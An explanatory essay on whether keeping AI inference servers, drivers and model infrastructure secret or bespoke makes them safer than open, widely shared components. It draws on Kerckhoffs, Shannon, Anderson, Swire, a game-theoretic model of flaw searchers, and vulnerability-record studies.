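# Secrecy and shared scrutiny in securing AI infrastructure and models

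## What "bespoke", "closed" and "shared" mean

Securing an AI system means protecting its chips, software and model from people who want to steal the model, read users' requests or take over the machines. Engineers disagree about how much secrecy helps. Some prefer technology that an organisation builds for itself and shows to nobody, because attackers then have little to study. Others prefer components that thousands of organisations run and anyone may inspect, because more people then find and fix the flaws. There is a similar disagreement about the models, which some developers publish for download and others keep on their own servers.

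A company that offers an AI model to customers needs an inference server, the software that loads the model and answers requests with it. The company can use vLLM, the standard choice, whose code anyone can read, or it can write its own server and keep the code private. *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) reports more than 5.6 million vLLM installations a month and 1,918 changes merged in June 2026, about 64 a day. *Project Update* (Smith) reports more than 2,000 contributors from over 50 major companies.

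Cloudflare, which runs AI models in data centres around the world, has done both. Krasnov and Galicer explain in *How we built the most efficient inference engine for Cloudflare’s network* that the company ran most of its models on vLLM but would not let outside code run beside its other services without a sandbox, a barrier that contains a program if it misbehaves. The sandbox took a lot of processing power, and under full load vLLM inside it used as much as 2.5 processor cores. So Cloudflare wrote its own server, Infire, and runs it without the sandbox. In the company's benchmark, Infire answered 40.9 requests a second on 0.25 cores, while sandboxed vLLM answered 37.1 on 2.5 cores. Cloudflare's main motive was efficiency, and Krasnov and Galicer do not argue that hiding the code makes it safe.

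vLLM is a common component, meaning that many organisations use it. Infire is a bespoke component, built for one organisation. vLLM is also open source (its human-readable code is public), while Infire is closed source. These are separate distinctions, and the word "shared" blurs them, because it can refer to shared use or to shared code.

### The layers of an AI system

The lowest layer of the system is the accelerator, the chip that does the arithmetic, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). Firmware is the software that runs inside the chip. NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware* describes a processor on some of the company's GPUs that starts the chip and takes over management tasks from the main computer. This processor's firmware comes as files with the driver, the software through which the operating system controls the chip.

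A single driver can be partly open and partly closed. NVIDIA's Linux driver has one part in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and another in user space, where ordinary programs run. NVIDIA ships the kernel part in two versions based on the same code, but publishes the source of only one. The user-space part is the same with both, and TechSpot noted that it stayed closed when NVIDIA moved towards the published kernel version in 2024.

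The operating system divides the machine among programs. Container software packages a program with everything it needs to run and separates it from other programs. gVisor, the sandbox Cloudflare put around vLLM, is a strict form of this separation. The inference server runs inside the container. In Infire, a web server receives the request and turns the text into numbers called tokens, a batcher groups requests so the GPU can process many together, and an engine runs them through the model.

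The engine loads the model weights, which are the numbers learned in training. The weights and the code to run them make up the model. The weights of one large model, Kimi K2.5, are about 560 gigabytes, according to Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov in *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*. They must all fit in GPU memory, which takes at least eight of NVIDIA's H100 chips. The last layer is the safeguards, which stop the model from giving harmful help. Developers train some of them into the weights and add others around the model, such as filters on requests and answers.

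A flaw low in this stack can defeat the security of the layers above it. Someone who controls the driver may be able to copy the weights out of GPU memory, however carefully Cloudflare wrote Infire. Even *CloakLM* (2026), a scheme for scrambling the layout of weights in that memory, assumes that the drivers, firmware and runtime software on the serving GPUs are trustworthy. A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must all work correctly for the system to be secure.

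Only Infire's own layer is bespoke. It runs on NVIDIA's chips and driver, and Cloudflare built it on hyper, a public library for handling web traffic, and on a public library from the AI company Hugging Face for converting text to tokens. A flaw in either library could also be a flaw in Infire.

### Flaws, fixes and the two forms of a program

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one in LLaMA-Factory, a popular open-source tool for training models further. The tool let users name an adapter, a small file of additional weights, and loaded it without a safety check. The loading function can run commands hidden in the file, so an attacker could publish an adapter containing such commands, enter its address in the tool and take control of the machine.

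Such a flaw is a zero-day until the maintainers learn of it. The fix is called a patch, and it protects only the people who install it. AI software mostly has the same kinds of flaws as other software. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), a study of 295 security advisories, found that the most common weaknesses were code injection, command injection and unsafe loading of stored data, and found none unique to language models. Experience with older software is therefore a reasonable guide to this layer.

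Programmers write source code, and a compiler usually turns it into a binary, the machine-readable form in which companies ship a program. Withholding the source does not fully hide the design, because a skilled reader can partly reconstruct it from the binary, a process called reverse engineering. Closed-source programs differ in whether outsiders get the binary. Everyone who installs Microsoft Windows receives it. Infire runs on Cloudflare's own machines, so outsiders normally have neither the source nor the binary, though Cloudflare's engineers have publicly shared a good deal about the design.

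### Kerckhoffs's principle and Shannon's maxim

The classic argument against depending on a secret design comes from military telegraphy. In January 1883, Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* set out six requirements for an army's cipher. The second was that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form, which is that security must lie only in the choice of keys and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

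Kerckhoffs had practical reasons. By "secret" he meant the tables, code dictionaries and devices that a cipher needed, and he expressly excluded the key. An army that gives these to many officers may lose one in any engagement, but if it gives them to only a few, most of its officers have no cipher. His requirements applied to a method that many commanders would use indefinitely and could not change at will. He accepted that a few people exchanging letters for a short time could manage with any number of ingenious schemes. An organisation that keeps a bespoke system among a handful of staff may fall between those two cases.

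His third requirement was that correspondents could change the key whenever they liked. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, think people often forget this requirement, and it matters a great deal for AI. Petitcolas generalises the two requirements into a rule that secrets should be few and easy to replace. A company can replace a stolen password in minutes, but replacing a leaked server design means rewriting the server, and nobody can recall leaked weights at all. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the weights resemble the message more than the key, because they are what the rest of the system exists to protect.

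The mathematical version appeared in 1949 in Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, which Diffie (2015) traces to a classified report of 1945. Shannon defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations T₁, T₂, …, Tₘ, each with a probability of use. The key selects one transformation, Tᵢ, which turns the message M into the enciphered text E = TᵢM. Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the whole family and all the probabilities, but not the particular key. Cryptographers shorten this to "the enemy knows the system".

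Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the system, partly to keep the mathematics tractable. He answered the objection that real enemies often do not know it by noting that uncertainty about the design can count as part of the key. If an enemy cannot tell which of three kinds of cipher is in use, they have to consider three possibilities instead of one. That is little extra secrecy, because a simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, already has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶. An entirely new design is harder to guess, but Shannon called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe" and argued that the owner of such a design must still expect the enemy to find it out eventually.

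Neither version of the principle requires anyone to publish a design, although Kerckhoffs did want military schools to teach ciphers openly. Both versions are about ciphers, where a designer can confine all the necessary secrecy to a short key. Most software has no equivalent of that key. For example, a strong password does not fix a program that runs commands hidden in a file. Extending the principle to inference servers therefore needs separate evidence.

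### Four properties under one name

People who call a system closed and bespoke may mean that its design is secret, that it is unlike other systems, that it is small and built for one purpose, or that few people can reach the thing it protects. Often they mean all four. The first three already come apart in ordinary software:

| Software | Source code | Who runs it | What it has to handle |
|---|---|---|---|
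| vLLM | Published | Many organisations | Over 1,000 model designs, over 600 accelerator types |
| Microsoft Windows | Withheld | More than a billion users | Almost any program |
| Infire | Withheld | Cloudflare | Cloudflare's chosen models and GPUs |
| vLLM's nightly benchmark suite | Published | The vLLM project | vLLM's own releases |

Windows has secret source code and is among the most widely used software. The benchmark suite, by contrast, is public code that one project wrote for its own use. NVIDIA's user-space driver is like Windows, closed but widely used. Armstrong (2024) points out in *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* that the same driver serves laptops and the most advanced AI workloads.

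A small system can also grow. When Cloudflare announced Infire, it ran one modest-sized model and targeted one generation of NVIDIA chips. Chen and colleagues describe later additions that let Infire spread a model of over a trillion parameters across many GPUs. Cloudflare had good reasons for each addition, but each gave the company more code to get right.

A component written from scratch can still have the same flaws as another. Dong and colleagues used the LLaMA-Factory flaw as a pattern to search a separate training tool, ms-swift, and found the same mistake. The two teams were solving the same problem, but their code was different. In ms-swift, the dangerous file reached the loading function by another route, through a command that the program assembled and ran.

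Whether access to a system is restricted depends on how an organisation runs it, not on which components it chose. Cloudflare uses a private engine to serve Kimi K2.5, but the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights. A company with a closed model, which customers can reach only through its owner's service, could run it on the open-source engine vLLM and still keep the weights secret.

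*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, separated these ideas in 1975 in what became a standard list of design principles. *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* summarises the list, which includes "economy of mechanism" (the design should be small and simple), "least privilege" (each part should have only the powers it needs) and "open design" (the design should not be secret). A small, tightly restricted, secret system follows the first two principles and breaks the third, so calling it closed and bespoke does not settle whether it is well designed.

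### Relying on secrecy and adding it

An engineer can use the best known protections and keep the resulting design secret. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that this may make an attack harder, because the attacker first has to work out how the system operates. They object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, which they say is risky, can create false confidence and, in their reading of the field's experience, tends to weaken designs over time.

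One way to tell the cases apart is to ask what would still stop an attacker who had the complete source code. Attackers already have the code for vLLM inside gVisor, and the sandbox is there to contain a successful attack. Infire has no such sandbox, so if its code leaked, Cloudflare would depend more heavily on the code being good. Galicer told Analytics India Magazine that this is acceptable because Infire is written in Rust, whose compiler rules out common memory errors. That argument is about quality rather than secrecy, and it covers only some kinds of flaw. A Rust program can still contain command injection or unsafe file loading, which are not memory errors. It is hard for outsiders to judge whether Cloudflare ended up safer, partly because they cannot read the code.

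### What each property costs

Swire's *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* compares two defenses for a house or fort, a pit hidden under leaves and a high wall. The pit may catch the first intruder, but the next one walks around it, while the wall works in plain sight. People who attack software can usually try many times and tell each other what they learn, so hidden defenses work poorly against them unless the defender keeps changing them. Swire's later article, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, weighs how much revealing something helps attackers who would otherwise have missed it against how much it helps defenders fix it.

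We can assess all four properties in the same way, by asking how each one burdens the attacker and the defender. An attacker has to spend time reconstructing a secret design, but its owner loses outsiders who might have reported flaws. An unusual system can stop an attack prepared for a common one, but its owner has to find and patch flaws without help from other users. A small system gives an attacker fewer places to look, though its owner can offer fewer features. Restricted access forces an attacker to get inside first, and it also keeps out researchers and customers who had good reasons to look.

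In June 2026, vLLM's automated tests ran for 13 million job-minutes. Luu estimates that the hardware partner organisations lend for them is worth millions of dollars a year. The tests mostly check for crashes, wrong answers and lost speed, so they provide little direct evidence of resistance to attack. Still, a company that writes its own server has to pay for its own tests before it spends anything looking for vulnerabilities.

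## Secret design: does hiding a system protect it?

The argument for hiding a design is that attackers have to learn how a system works before they can attack it, and the effort this takes deters some of them. Critics of secrecy accept this to some degree, but they dispute how much effort a hidden design adds for attackers. They also point out that other people have to make the same effort to learn how the system works.

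### The premises and the replies to them

Hoepman and Jacobs (2008) note in *Increased security through open source* that attackers can learn a good deal about a program without its source code. Debuggers let them run it one step at a time, and disassemblers turn the binary into readable instructions. Source code also leaks. Code for Diebold voting machines appeared on the internet, and researchers who read it found serious programming errors. When parts of the source of Microsoft's Windows NT became public, someone published an attack based on it within days. The Windows leak supports both sides, because it suggests that secrecy had been slowing attackers down and that this protection ended on the day of the leak.

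Customers had copies of both products, but outsiders have no copy of Infire, Cloudflare's private inference server, to disassemble. The first premise is therefore stronger for software like Infire, at least until an insider or intruder copies the code.

The second premise, that learning takes effort, is true of the first attacker, who can then tell the others. Swire interviewed network security experts and came away thinking that such knowledge often spreads surprisingly slowly. Many attackers follow somebody else's script and don't know what went wrong when a step fails. Swire concluded that secrecy has a limited practical benefit against these attackers. A defender facing a determined and competent enemy should assume the enemy knows about any known flaw. A company that fears a foreign intelligence service will steal its model weights should make this assumption.

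The effort of reverse-engineering a secret design also deters people who would have helped secure it. An outside researcher has to do the same work as a criminal, usually for less money. Secrecy may also make the owner complacent. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, wrote that his team had long experience of vendors who kept quiet about flaws and fixed them only when forced to, for example by television publicity. He also described a vendor that had nine months' warning before publication and spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame.

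Those vendors sold products to other people and had past assurances to defend. A company that runs its own server bears more of the loss from a break-in, so it has a stronger reason to fix the flaws it finds. But it doesn't face a researcher who will publish them on a fixed date. Companies also keep designs secret for commercial reasons, a motive that Swire's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* treats separately from security. A company's preference for secrecy is therefore weak evidence that secrecy makes its systems safer.

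### Anderson's symmetry argument

Anderson argued that under ideal conditions openness favors neither attackers nor defenders, because it speeds up both equally. Both sides of this dispute think it favors one or the other.

His argument comes from reliability growth theory, which describes how software fails less often as testers remove its flaws. Testers find the obvious flaws first. After ten minutes they might find one that causes a failure every ten minutes on average, and after half an hour one that causes a failure every 42 minutes. A large program needs roughly 10,000 hours of testing before it will run for 10,000 hours between failures.

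Suppose flaw i causes a failure in a random test with probability Eᵢ. The chance that it is still undetected after t tests is about e^(−Eᵢt). To get the probability E that the next test causes a failure, add up what the surviving flaws contribute:

E = Σ Eᵢ e^(−Eᵢt) ≈ K/t

K is a constant that reflects the initial quality of the code. Each term in the sum shrinks exponentially, but the total shrinks much more slowly, because a large program has flaws ranging from common to very rare. By time t the testers have removed most of the common ones, and the very rare ones hardly ever cause a failure. Most of the remaining failures come from flaws that turn up about once in t tests.

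Now suppose that hiding the source makes every flaw λ times harder to find. Take K = 1, 10,000 hours of testing and λ = 5:

- If everyone has the source, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a flaw.
- If the testers had the source and the attacker does not, the attacker needs about 50,000 hours.
- If nobody outside the design team had the source, including the testers, their 10,000 hours did the work of 2,000. An attacker with the source would need 2,000 hours to find a flaw, and one without it needs five times as long, which is 10,000 hours again.

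In the last case λ cancels out. Anderson later cited an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems.

A company that writes its own software will hope to be in the second case, since its own staff can read the code. Anderson argues that in-house testing soon stops mattering. Dozens of employees may test a large commercial product for months, but tens of thousands of outside users then try it without the source. Even if λ were 100, the users' combined effort would soon outweigh the employees'.

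That answer does not work for a bespoke component. The company keeps its factor of λ, but it has no outside users, so all the testing is its own. By the formula, 10,000 hours of in-house testing with λ = 5 gives as much protection as 50,000 hours of testing on a public component of the same initial quality. The bespoke component is safer only if λ is larger than the ratio of public to in-house testing. For a private inference server compared with something as widely used as vLLM, that ratio could be large. Anything that makes flaws easier to find without the source code, as AI tools may, reduces λ.

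### What breaks the symmetry

Some readers thought Anderson claimed that open systems are never better than closed ones. He corrected them in a 2005 chapter, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, by comparing his result with a theorem about auctions. In theory, every well-behaved type of auction raises the same revenue, but in practice small changes in the rules made a huge difference to what European governments earned from selling mobile phone spectrum. The theorem is useful because an auction designer can use it to identify which departures from the ideal to look for.

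Anderson's result requires a program with enough flaws for statistics to work. The flaws must be independent, testers must find them at random, and somebody must fix each one as soon as it is found. Real systems depart from these conditions in several ways, some of which favour secrecy.

Fixes are often slow. According to a study that Anderson cites, IBM fixed flaws in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. Attackers can exploit a flaw that defenders know about but have not fixed. A closed system can also have a timing advantage when a researcher publishes a new type of attack, because anyone can quickly check whether it works on Linux by reading the source, whereas checking Windows means building special tests.

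Finding one flaw in a system also tends to lead researchers to related ones. Banks protect cash machine PINs with special cryptographic processors, whose design was relatively obscure. For about 20 years, few people outside the payment industry paid them any attention. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and Anderson judged that the technology had become largely ineffective. The earlier lack of published attacks was weak evidence that the design was strong, because hardly anyone had been looking for flaws.

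Attackers and testers don't search at random either. Volunteers mostly fix the failures that annoy them. In Anderson's example, an enemy government might study the Linux software that runs smartcard readers far harder than any volunteer would. Publishing code lets people scrutinize it but doesn't ensure that anyone will. But programmers who expect strangers to read their code may write it more carefully, which would give open systems a lower K from the start.

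The departure Anderson considered most relevant to security helps attackers whether the source is open or closed. If a program has a million flaws, and each would take a billion hours to find on average, an attacker who needs only one will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, which leaves roughly a 999 in 1,000 chance that the attacker's flaw is still there. For such a program, having fewer flaws to begin with helps much more than hiding them.

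Anderson did not say which of these effects is largest, and he called for data to settle it.

### When disclosure helps

Swire's account of repeated attacks is more useful for judging a particular system. Secrecy does little to protect mass-market software, because someone who buys a copy can attack it at home as often as they like, learn from each try and post the results.

In a 2004 exchange with Swire on a security mailing list, the security researcher Dave Aitel objected that an attacker needs only one copy of a program, because they can run it as many times as they like (Aitel 2004, *Security & Obscurity*). Swire replied that this isn't true when the program runs on somebody else's system and the attacker has no continuous access to it. Most closed AI services work this way. Outsiders can send requests, but the owner can watch for suspicious ones and cut off the account. Attackers can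 still try repeatedly, though each try takes more effort and teaches them less than it would on their own machine.

Swire makes an exception for surveillance. An intruder who walks past a hidden camera may learn nothing from it, so secrecy keeps working even after many attacks. By this reasoning, a company could publish its server's code and still keep secret how it detects intruders. Defenders who keep changing their defenses can also randomize them across copies of a program, but software that keeps changing may stop working properly with other software.

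The other half of Swire's model is how much disclosure helps defenders. According to *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, it helps them most when a product has many users, the vendor can't reach the friendly users privately, and nobody can order them to install a fix. Swire called this the open source paradigm. In his military paradigm, an army has a chain of command and knows who its own people are, so it can distribute a fix without telling the enemy.

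Advocates of openness often add that disclosure does little harm because attackers already know about the flaws. Swire took this to assume that outsiders already know everything relevant. Adam Shostack, a security specialist, suggested on the Shostack + Friends Blog that attackers only have to know enough of the relevant information for the argument to hold. He divided information about flaws into a public market, a restricted one for official sharing groups, and an underground one.

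Like the army, a company with a bespoke server is the system's only user, and its own engineers can install a patch the same day. It therefore does not need disclosure to spread fixes, but it could benefit if outsiders find flaws its staff missed.

### Exposure now, security later

That benefit takes time, while the harm from disclosure is immediate. Hoepman and Jacobs distinguish three things that people tend to call security. They define a system's security as the number and severity of its flaws. Its exposure is the likelihood of a successful attack, which also depends on whether attackers know about the flaws and want to use them. Risk combines exposure with the damage an attack would do.

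When a company publishes its source code, the system's security doesn't change that day because publishing adds no flaws, but its exposure rises because the existing flaws are easier to see. Hoepman and Jacobs expect security to improve and exposure to fall afterwards, as readers report flaws and programmers take more care, and they believe this long-term gain outweighs the short period of greater exposure. The exposure of a closed system also rises over time as attackers learn about it, but the owner may not notice.

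Their conclusion depends on competent people reading the code, and they admit that nothing guarantees this. Part of their case concerns customers who depend on a vendor, because only the vendor can patch a closed product, and it may be slow or go out of business. A company that wrote its own server can patch it without waiting for a vendor.

They also limit their argument to general-purpose computers, because owners often cannot patch the software in embedded devices. The same concern applies to the circuits of an AI chip, which nobody can change after manufacture. If outsiders discover a flaw in them, the chip could remain exposed for as long as it is in use. For model weights, even a short period of exposure may be too long, since nobody can recall a stolen copy. An owner who wants to publish code that protects valuable weights has good reason to pay for a thorough review first.

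### Park and Park's game

Whether the outside help comes depends on who decides to look. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, October 2026), by an economist and a computer scientist, models that decision as a game. Park and Park describe their model as the first rigorous one of the question.

The simplest version has two systems that differ only in the cost of examining them, which is zero for the open system and k for the closed one. Here, a system counts as more open if its owner publishes the source code, promises not to sue researchers, or pays them for reports.

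Each of two searchers is bad with probability β and good otherwise, and neither knows the other's type. A good searcher reports a flaw so that the owner can fix it, and a bad one exploits or sells it. Finding the flaw first is worth V_B to a bad searcher and V_G to a good one, with V_B > V_G, because criminals can usually earn more from a flaw than honest researchers can. Each searcher can examine one system or neither. A searcher who examines a system alone is sure to find its flaw. If both choose the same system, the more skilled one is more likely to find the flaw first.

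A searcher's expected payoff from either system is V times their chance of finding its flaw first, minus k if the system is closed. So a searcher chooses the closed system when it raises their chance of being first by more than k/V.

Suppose V_B = 10, V_G = 2 and k = 3. A bad searcher examines the closed system if doing so raises their chance by more than 3/10, or 30 percentage points. A good searcher would need a rise of more than 3/2, or 150 points, which is impossible. Good searchers therefore never examine the closed system, so anyone who finds a flaw in it is bad.

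With k = 1, the thresholds fall to 10 points for a bad searcher and 50 for a good one, so some good searchers might now examine the closed system. For example, a good searcher might beat the rival only 25% of the time on the open system. If the rival is sure to be there, moving to the closed system raises the searcher's chance to 100%, a gain of 75 points. Bad searchers still move more readily, so they remain over-represented among the people examining the closed system.

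Park and Park's Lemma 1 is the general result that, if V_B is at least 2k, a flaw in the closed system, given that someone finds it, is more likely to have a bad finder than a flaw in the open system. This condition matters because a closed system could have a high share of bad finders and still suffer few attacks if hardly anyone finds flaws in it.

### When nobody looks

The exception is when V_B is less than 2k. If k = 6 and V_B is still 10, two equally skilled bad searchers who share the open system each have a half chance of a prize worth 10, so each expects 5. Either could move to the closed system and be certain of the prize, but after the cost of 6 would gain only 4. Both therefore stay, and secrecy protects the closed system because nobody examines it.

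Even then the protection is not certain. A weak bad searcher with a one-in-four chance on the open system expects 2.5 there, so he would rather attack the hidden system and get 4. If the prize rises to 20, the other bad searchers will move to the hidden system too, because they expect 14 there and 10 if they stay. The flaw also remains in the hidden system, because no good searcher has looked for it.

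### Many searchers

Real systems attract more than two searchers, so Park and Park extend the game to a large and uncertain number. Searchers now differ in how much they value a find, and bad ones tend to value it more. Theorem 1 has three parts:

- Given that someone finds a flaw, the finder is more likely to be good if the system is open.
- With enough searchers, the overall chance that a good searcher finds the flaw first is higher for the open system.
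- With enough searchers, the overall chance that a bad searcher finds it first is higher for the closed system, provided that bad searchers are clearly over-represented among the most highly motivated.

The second and third parts answer the objection that few people of any kind might find flaws in a closed system. As more people search the open system, each one's chance of being first shrinks towards zero. Eventually someone with enough at stake finds it worthwhile to pay k to search the closed system, where there is less competition. With enough searchers, somebody almost certainly finds the flaw in each system, so the only remaining question is who finds it.

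A second extension allows many systems with different values and costs, and reaches much the same result.

### Testing the assumptions

The theorem requires many searchers. In the appendix, Park and Park estimate how many are enough, assuming that one searcher in five is bad and trying a range of examination costs, skill differences and rewards. Their estimates range from 6 to 4,303. The lowest is for a case where a find is worth twice as much to the average bad searcher as to the average good one, examination costs are low and skills are similar. The highest is for a case where good searchers value a find almost as much as bad ones, examination costs are high and skills vary widely. The estimates are cautious upper limits, and most are below 100.

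The highest cost in those estimates equals what finding a flaw is worth to the average bad searcher. Park and Park think much higher costs are unrealistic, because people have found flaws in closed systems for decades. But many of those systems were products that researchers could buy and take apart. A server program that never leaves its owner's data centre could cost a lot more to examine, and it might attract fewer than six outsiders.

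The main proof also assumes no upper limit on how much a searcher might value a find, so someone is always willing to examine the system, whatever the cost k. The appendix shows that the proof still works with a limit if it is high enough. For example, suppose one searcher in five is bad, and a good searcher is at most half as likely as a bad one to have a motivation near the top of the range. Then the proof works if the most motivated searchers value the find at more than 2.5 times k. A state that wants a rival's best model probably would, but an ordinary criminal might not.

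The theorem assumes that examining an open system takes no effort, but reading a large codebase takes time. The result still holds if examination is effortless for a small fraction of good searchers, such as users who stumble on a flaw by accident. If it takes everyone some effort, however, then as the number of searchers grows, only the most motivated people examine either system, and the share of bad searchers approaches the same level in both. The theorem can then fail when the number of searchers is very large. Park and Park expect the open system to remain safer for realistic numbers, since a small amount of effort barely changes who searches where, but they argue this informally and do not prove it.

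In the model, good and bad searchers also have the same distribution of skill, which isolates the effect of their different rewards. The paper acknowledges that other differences could strengthen or weaken the result. If the bad searchers are intelligence agencies and the good ones are hobbyists, opening a system will attract less useful help than the model predicts.

The most important omission for bespoke systems is the owner's review team. The players are all outsiders who choose where to look, but a company can pay staff to examine its system regardless of what the outsiders do. The table compares the two-searcher game without reviewers to a version in which each system has one in-house reviewer, who reads the code at no extra cost and reports what they find. Both versions assume that everyone is equally skilled, one outsider in ten is bad, and the rewards are still 10 and 2.

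| Cost k | In-house reviewers | Bad searcher is first in the closed system | Bad searcher is first in the open system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 19% | 0% |
| 3 | None | 19% | 0% |
| 6 | None | 0% | 10% |
| 1 | One for each system | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | One for each system | 0% | 7% |

Without reviewers, the closed system is worse at both k = 1 and k = 3, because every bad searcher goes there and no good one does. With reviewers, the closed system is better at k = 3. A bad searcher who moves there has to compete with the reviewer, so moving raises their chance of being first by at most 17 percentage points, from a third to a half. They need a gain of 30 points to move, so they stay with the open system. At k = 1 they need only 10 points, and the closed system is still worse.

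The percentages depend on the simple set-up, but they show that a closed system with competent reviewers can be safer if it is expensive enough to examine. This advantage is easy to lose. If the prize in the k = 3 case doubles to 20, bad searchers need a gain of only 15 points to make examination worthwhile, and some will start examining the closed system again. AI tools could have the same effect by lowering the cost of examination.

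## Public scrutiny: what the vulnerability data show

Anderson wanted data to settle which side gains more from openness, and researchers have since collected a good deal of it. Much of their work bears on the programmer Eric Raymond's slogan, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Raymond meant that if enough people read and use a program, somebody will quickly notice each flaw and somebody will see how to fix it.

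Supporters of open source often expect open programs to have fewer flaws, suffer fewer attacks, and have their flaws found and fixed sooner. Some of these predictions can be true without the others. For example, an open program could get its fixes sooner than a closed one and still attract more attacks, because attackers can read the fixes too.

### What a vulnerability record counts

Nobody can count all the flaws in a program, so researchers count the ones that people have reported. Most public reports get a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database adds details such as a severity score. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) analysed all 176,384 CVE records published between January 2024 and October 2026.

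The number of records depends heavily on how hard people look. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Microsoft, Apple, Google, the Linux Foundation and other large software producers early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities. By June, Mosk found, these organisations were disclosing more than four times as many flaws a month as their 2025 average. They were mostly finding flaws that were already there, since their software had not become four times worse in half a year.

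A flaw also enters the record only if somebody publishes it. Closed vendors can fix a flaw in a routine update and never mention it, which happens more often with proprietary software, according to *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022). Open projects do it too. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) describes a group of flaws that developers had patched, on average, 331 days before anyone reported them. The paper covers only unusually delayed cases, so it doesn't show how common quiet fixes are. But when an open project fixes a flaw quietly, attackers can work out the flaw from the published change while users still don't know they need to update.

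Records also reflect what a few organisations choose to catalogue. Before Glasswing, about a third of the records for firms outside the programme came from three issuers that specialise in small web applications and plugins for WordPress, the website software. A difference in total counts between two kinds of software could therefore reflect these issuers' cataloguing habits.

Public vulnerability records hardly exist for bespoke components. CVE numbers are used to alert a product's users that they need to update it, and a private server has no outside users. If Cloudflare finds a flaw in Infire, it can fix the flaw and has little reason to request a number. The absence of CVEs for an in-house component is therefore no evidence that the component is secure. Testers have examined custom-built weapon systems, but companies seldom publish comparable results about their own servers, so the evidence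 on open and closed code comes almost entirely from widely used products.

### Open and closed products compared

A 2011 analysis compared eight open-source and nine closed-source software packages, all widely used. It covered programs that do similar jobs, such as Firefox and Internet Explorer, or the Apache and Microsoft web servers. The figures below are medians across the packages in each group.

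| Measure | Open source | Closed source |
|---|---|---|
| Typical severity of published flaws, out of 10 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Share of published flaws that were highly severe | 30% | 46% |
| Share of published flaws still without a patch in early 2009 | 18% | 30% |

The open packages did better on all three measures. The differences in severity were not statistically significant, though the second came close (p = 0.06), and the analysis found no significant difference between open and closed software. With only 17 packages, a test could detect only a large difference, so the data are too limited to show either that open source is better or that the two are equal.

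The differences between vendors were much clearer. Microsoft had left only 4% of the published flaws in Office 2003 unpatched, but two thirds of those in its web browser and email program. The share of flaws left unpatched varied far more among the closed packages than among the open ones, and none of the open packages had an extremely bad record. A buyer would have learned more from a vendor's patching history than from whether it published its code.

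The analysis also found that people kept reporting flaws at a roughly steady rate in 12 of the 17 packages, whether or not the source was open. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010) examined the period just after a new version's release, using up to a decade of data on popular open- and closed-source programs. It found that factors outside the software influenced how soon people found the first flaws much more than the software's own properties did.

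The differences may be small partly because popular closed products also get a lot of outside scrutiny. By Mosk's count, the Glasswing participants' own teams had found 13% of the published flaws in their products before Glasswing. Outside individuals had found 34% and other organisations 27%, while the finders of the rest are unknown. The 13% figure probably understates the in-house share, because a firm can fix flaws it finds itself without publishing them. Even so, companies with some of the largest security teams in the world were learning about many flaws from outsiders, who often could not read the products' source code. For the owner of a bespoke server, whether outsiders can get hold of the software is therefore more relevant than whether it is open or closed.

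### How long flaws survive

If having many people examine a program makes it safer, flaws in a fixed body of code should become rarer as people find them. Eric Rescorla doubted that this happens. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, he could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years, which would mean that finding and fixing flaws had barely reduced the number left.

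Ozment and Schechter tested this in *Milk or Wine* (2006) on OpenBSD, an open source operating system whose developers put security first. They started with the version released in May 1998 and traced each flaw reported over the next 7.5 years to the version that had introduced it. Of the 140 flaws, 87 were already in the starting version. Excluding the first report, which only marked the start of the period, people reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half and 28 in the second, so the supply did seem to be shrinking.

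The rate at which people reported old flaws fell slowly, however. Half of the old flaws that people eventually reported had survived for at least 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter fitted seven statistical models to the reports, and only one fit acceptably. In that model, the expected rate fell from 0.051 reports a day to 0.024. The curve is shaped much like Anderson's K/t, in which each further improvement takes longer than the one before. If the trend continued, the rate would take about seven years to halve and another 13 to halve again.

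Vulnerability reports don't record how many people were looking, so the decline could partly be because people lost interest in searching old code. Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They also found that both became less vulnerable with time, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones did. If so, the improvement came from years of repair, which a newly written server has not had.

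Alexopoulos and colleagues measured how long flaws last in 11 open source projects. For each flaw, they started from the change that fixed it and used the project's public history to estimate when the faulty code first appeared. They checked this method against 1,171 flaws whose origins people had traced by hand, then applied it to a set of 5,914. The table gives some of the results in years.

| Project | What it does | Average lifetime of a flaw | Median |
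|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | Web browser | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| FFmpeg | Video and audio processing | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Firefox | Web browser | 3.7 | 3.0 |
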